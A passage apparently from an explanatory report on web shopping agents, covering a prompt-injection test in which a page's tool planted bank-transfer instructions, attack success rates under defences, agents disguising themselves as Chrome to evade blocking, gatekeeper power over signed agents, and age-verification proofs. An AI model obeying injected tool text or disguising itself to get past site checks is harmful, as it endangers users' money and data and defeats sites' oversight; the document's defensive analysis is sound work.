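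In another test, a tool on one page returned instructions to make a bank transfer, and the agent then moved to a second page. Removing the first page's tools reduced the attack's success rate only from 80% to 70%, because the instructions were already in the agent's conversation. The rate fell to zero when the system also stopped treating text from the first page's tool as trusted.

The researchers used a JavaScript imitation of the browser feature and ran all the agents on one language model, so other browsers and models may produce quite different rates. A hostile script inside a shop's page can do a lot of harm even without an agent, because it can read the page and press its buttons. An agent also gives the script access to information the agent holds, including the user's chat and anything read on other sites. A shop could avoid much of this by keeping other companies' scripts off pages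 that offer tools, though a shop that depends on advertising may not want to.

### Using identification to shut out rivals

A shop that can reliably recognize agents can also block them. Amazon runs its own shopping agents and has blocked Meta's. If agents signed their requests, a shop could exclude every competitor's agent with a short list of addresses, while an agent that imitates Chrome might get through. Honest agents would then do worse than dishonest ones, and developers would have good reason not to sign.

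Defenders of signing can reply that disguise doesn't protect competition for long, because sites respond with stricter checks. Identification also leaves better evidence. If a shop admits its own agent and rejects 20 signed competitors that behave equally well, a competition authority can see the pattern in the shop's logs. If the agents are disguised, the shop can claim it was blocking bots.

This reply depends on authorities being willing to act, and they are usually slow. In the meantime, signing is most attractive where the site offers something in return, such as fewer CAPTCHAs or a higher limit on requests. Where a site blocks every agent, signed or not, a signature gains the user nothing in the short run. The agent's developer then has a fair complaint, but the agent should still not disguise itself, for the same reasons it should not bypass any other check.

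### A few companies as gatekeepers

Most site owners will leave their policy on agents to the company that filters their traffic, and Cloudflare alone serves roughly a fifth of all websites. If Cloudflare's default settings treat an agent as unknown, much of the web may be closed to that agent even though no site owner made a decision about it. Cloudflare also helped write the draft, as did Google, which has its own browser and agent.

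The draft itself is fairly open. An operator can sign without registering with anyone, and any site can verify a signature without Cloudflare's help. A two-person company can publish a key as easily as OpenAI can, but its signature only identifies it as a company that sites don't know. Gatekeepers can still decide whose signatures to accept, even though an open protocol keeps them from controlling who may sign. Published admission rules, a way to appeal and several competing lists would reduce that power, but the protocol includes none of these.

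Proofs about people also depend on organizations that decide who can issue or get them. The European Commission's *Commission urges fast rollout of age verification app* (2026) announces a list of approved providers, which at least puts a public body in charge of the criteria. Bednar objects that the EU system relies on Google and Apple to confirm that a device runs approved software, which lets those two companies decide which phones qualify. Under the August revision, the system still verifies the app's integrity when it issues proofs, so someone with an unusual phone may not get any.

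EFF asks who will be left out altogether, and describes zero-knowledge proofs as only part of a solution. More services may well start to require a proof. Burt (2026), in *EU Commission proposes broad scope for tiered age assurance*, reports that the Kids Act would extend age checks to app stores, games and AI services. A person without a passport or a smartphone could then fail check after check, whatever her age. Sites need to offer her another route, such as a check by a member of staff, and her agent can help her find it.
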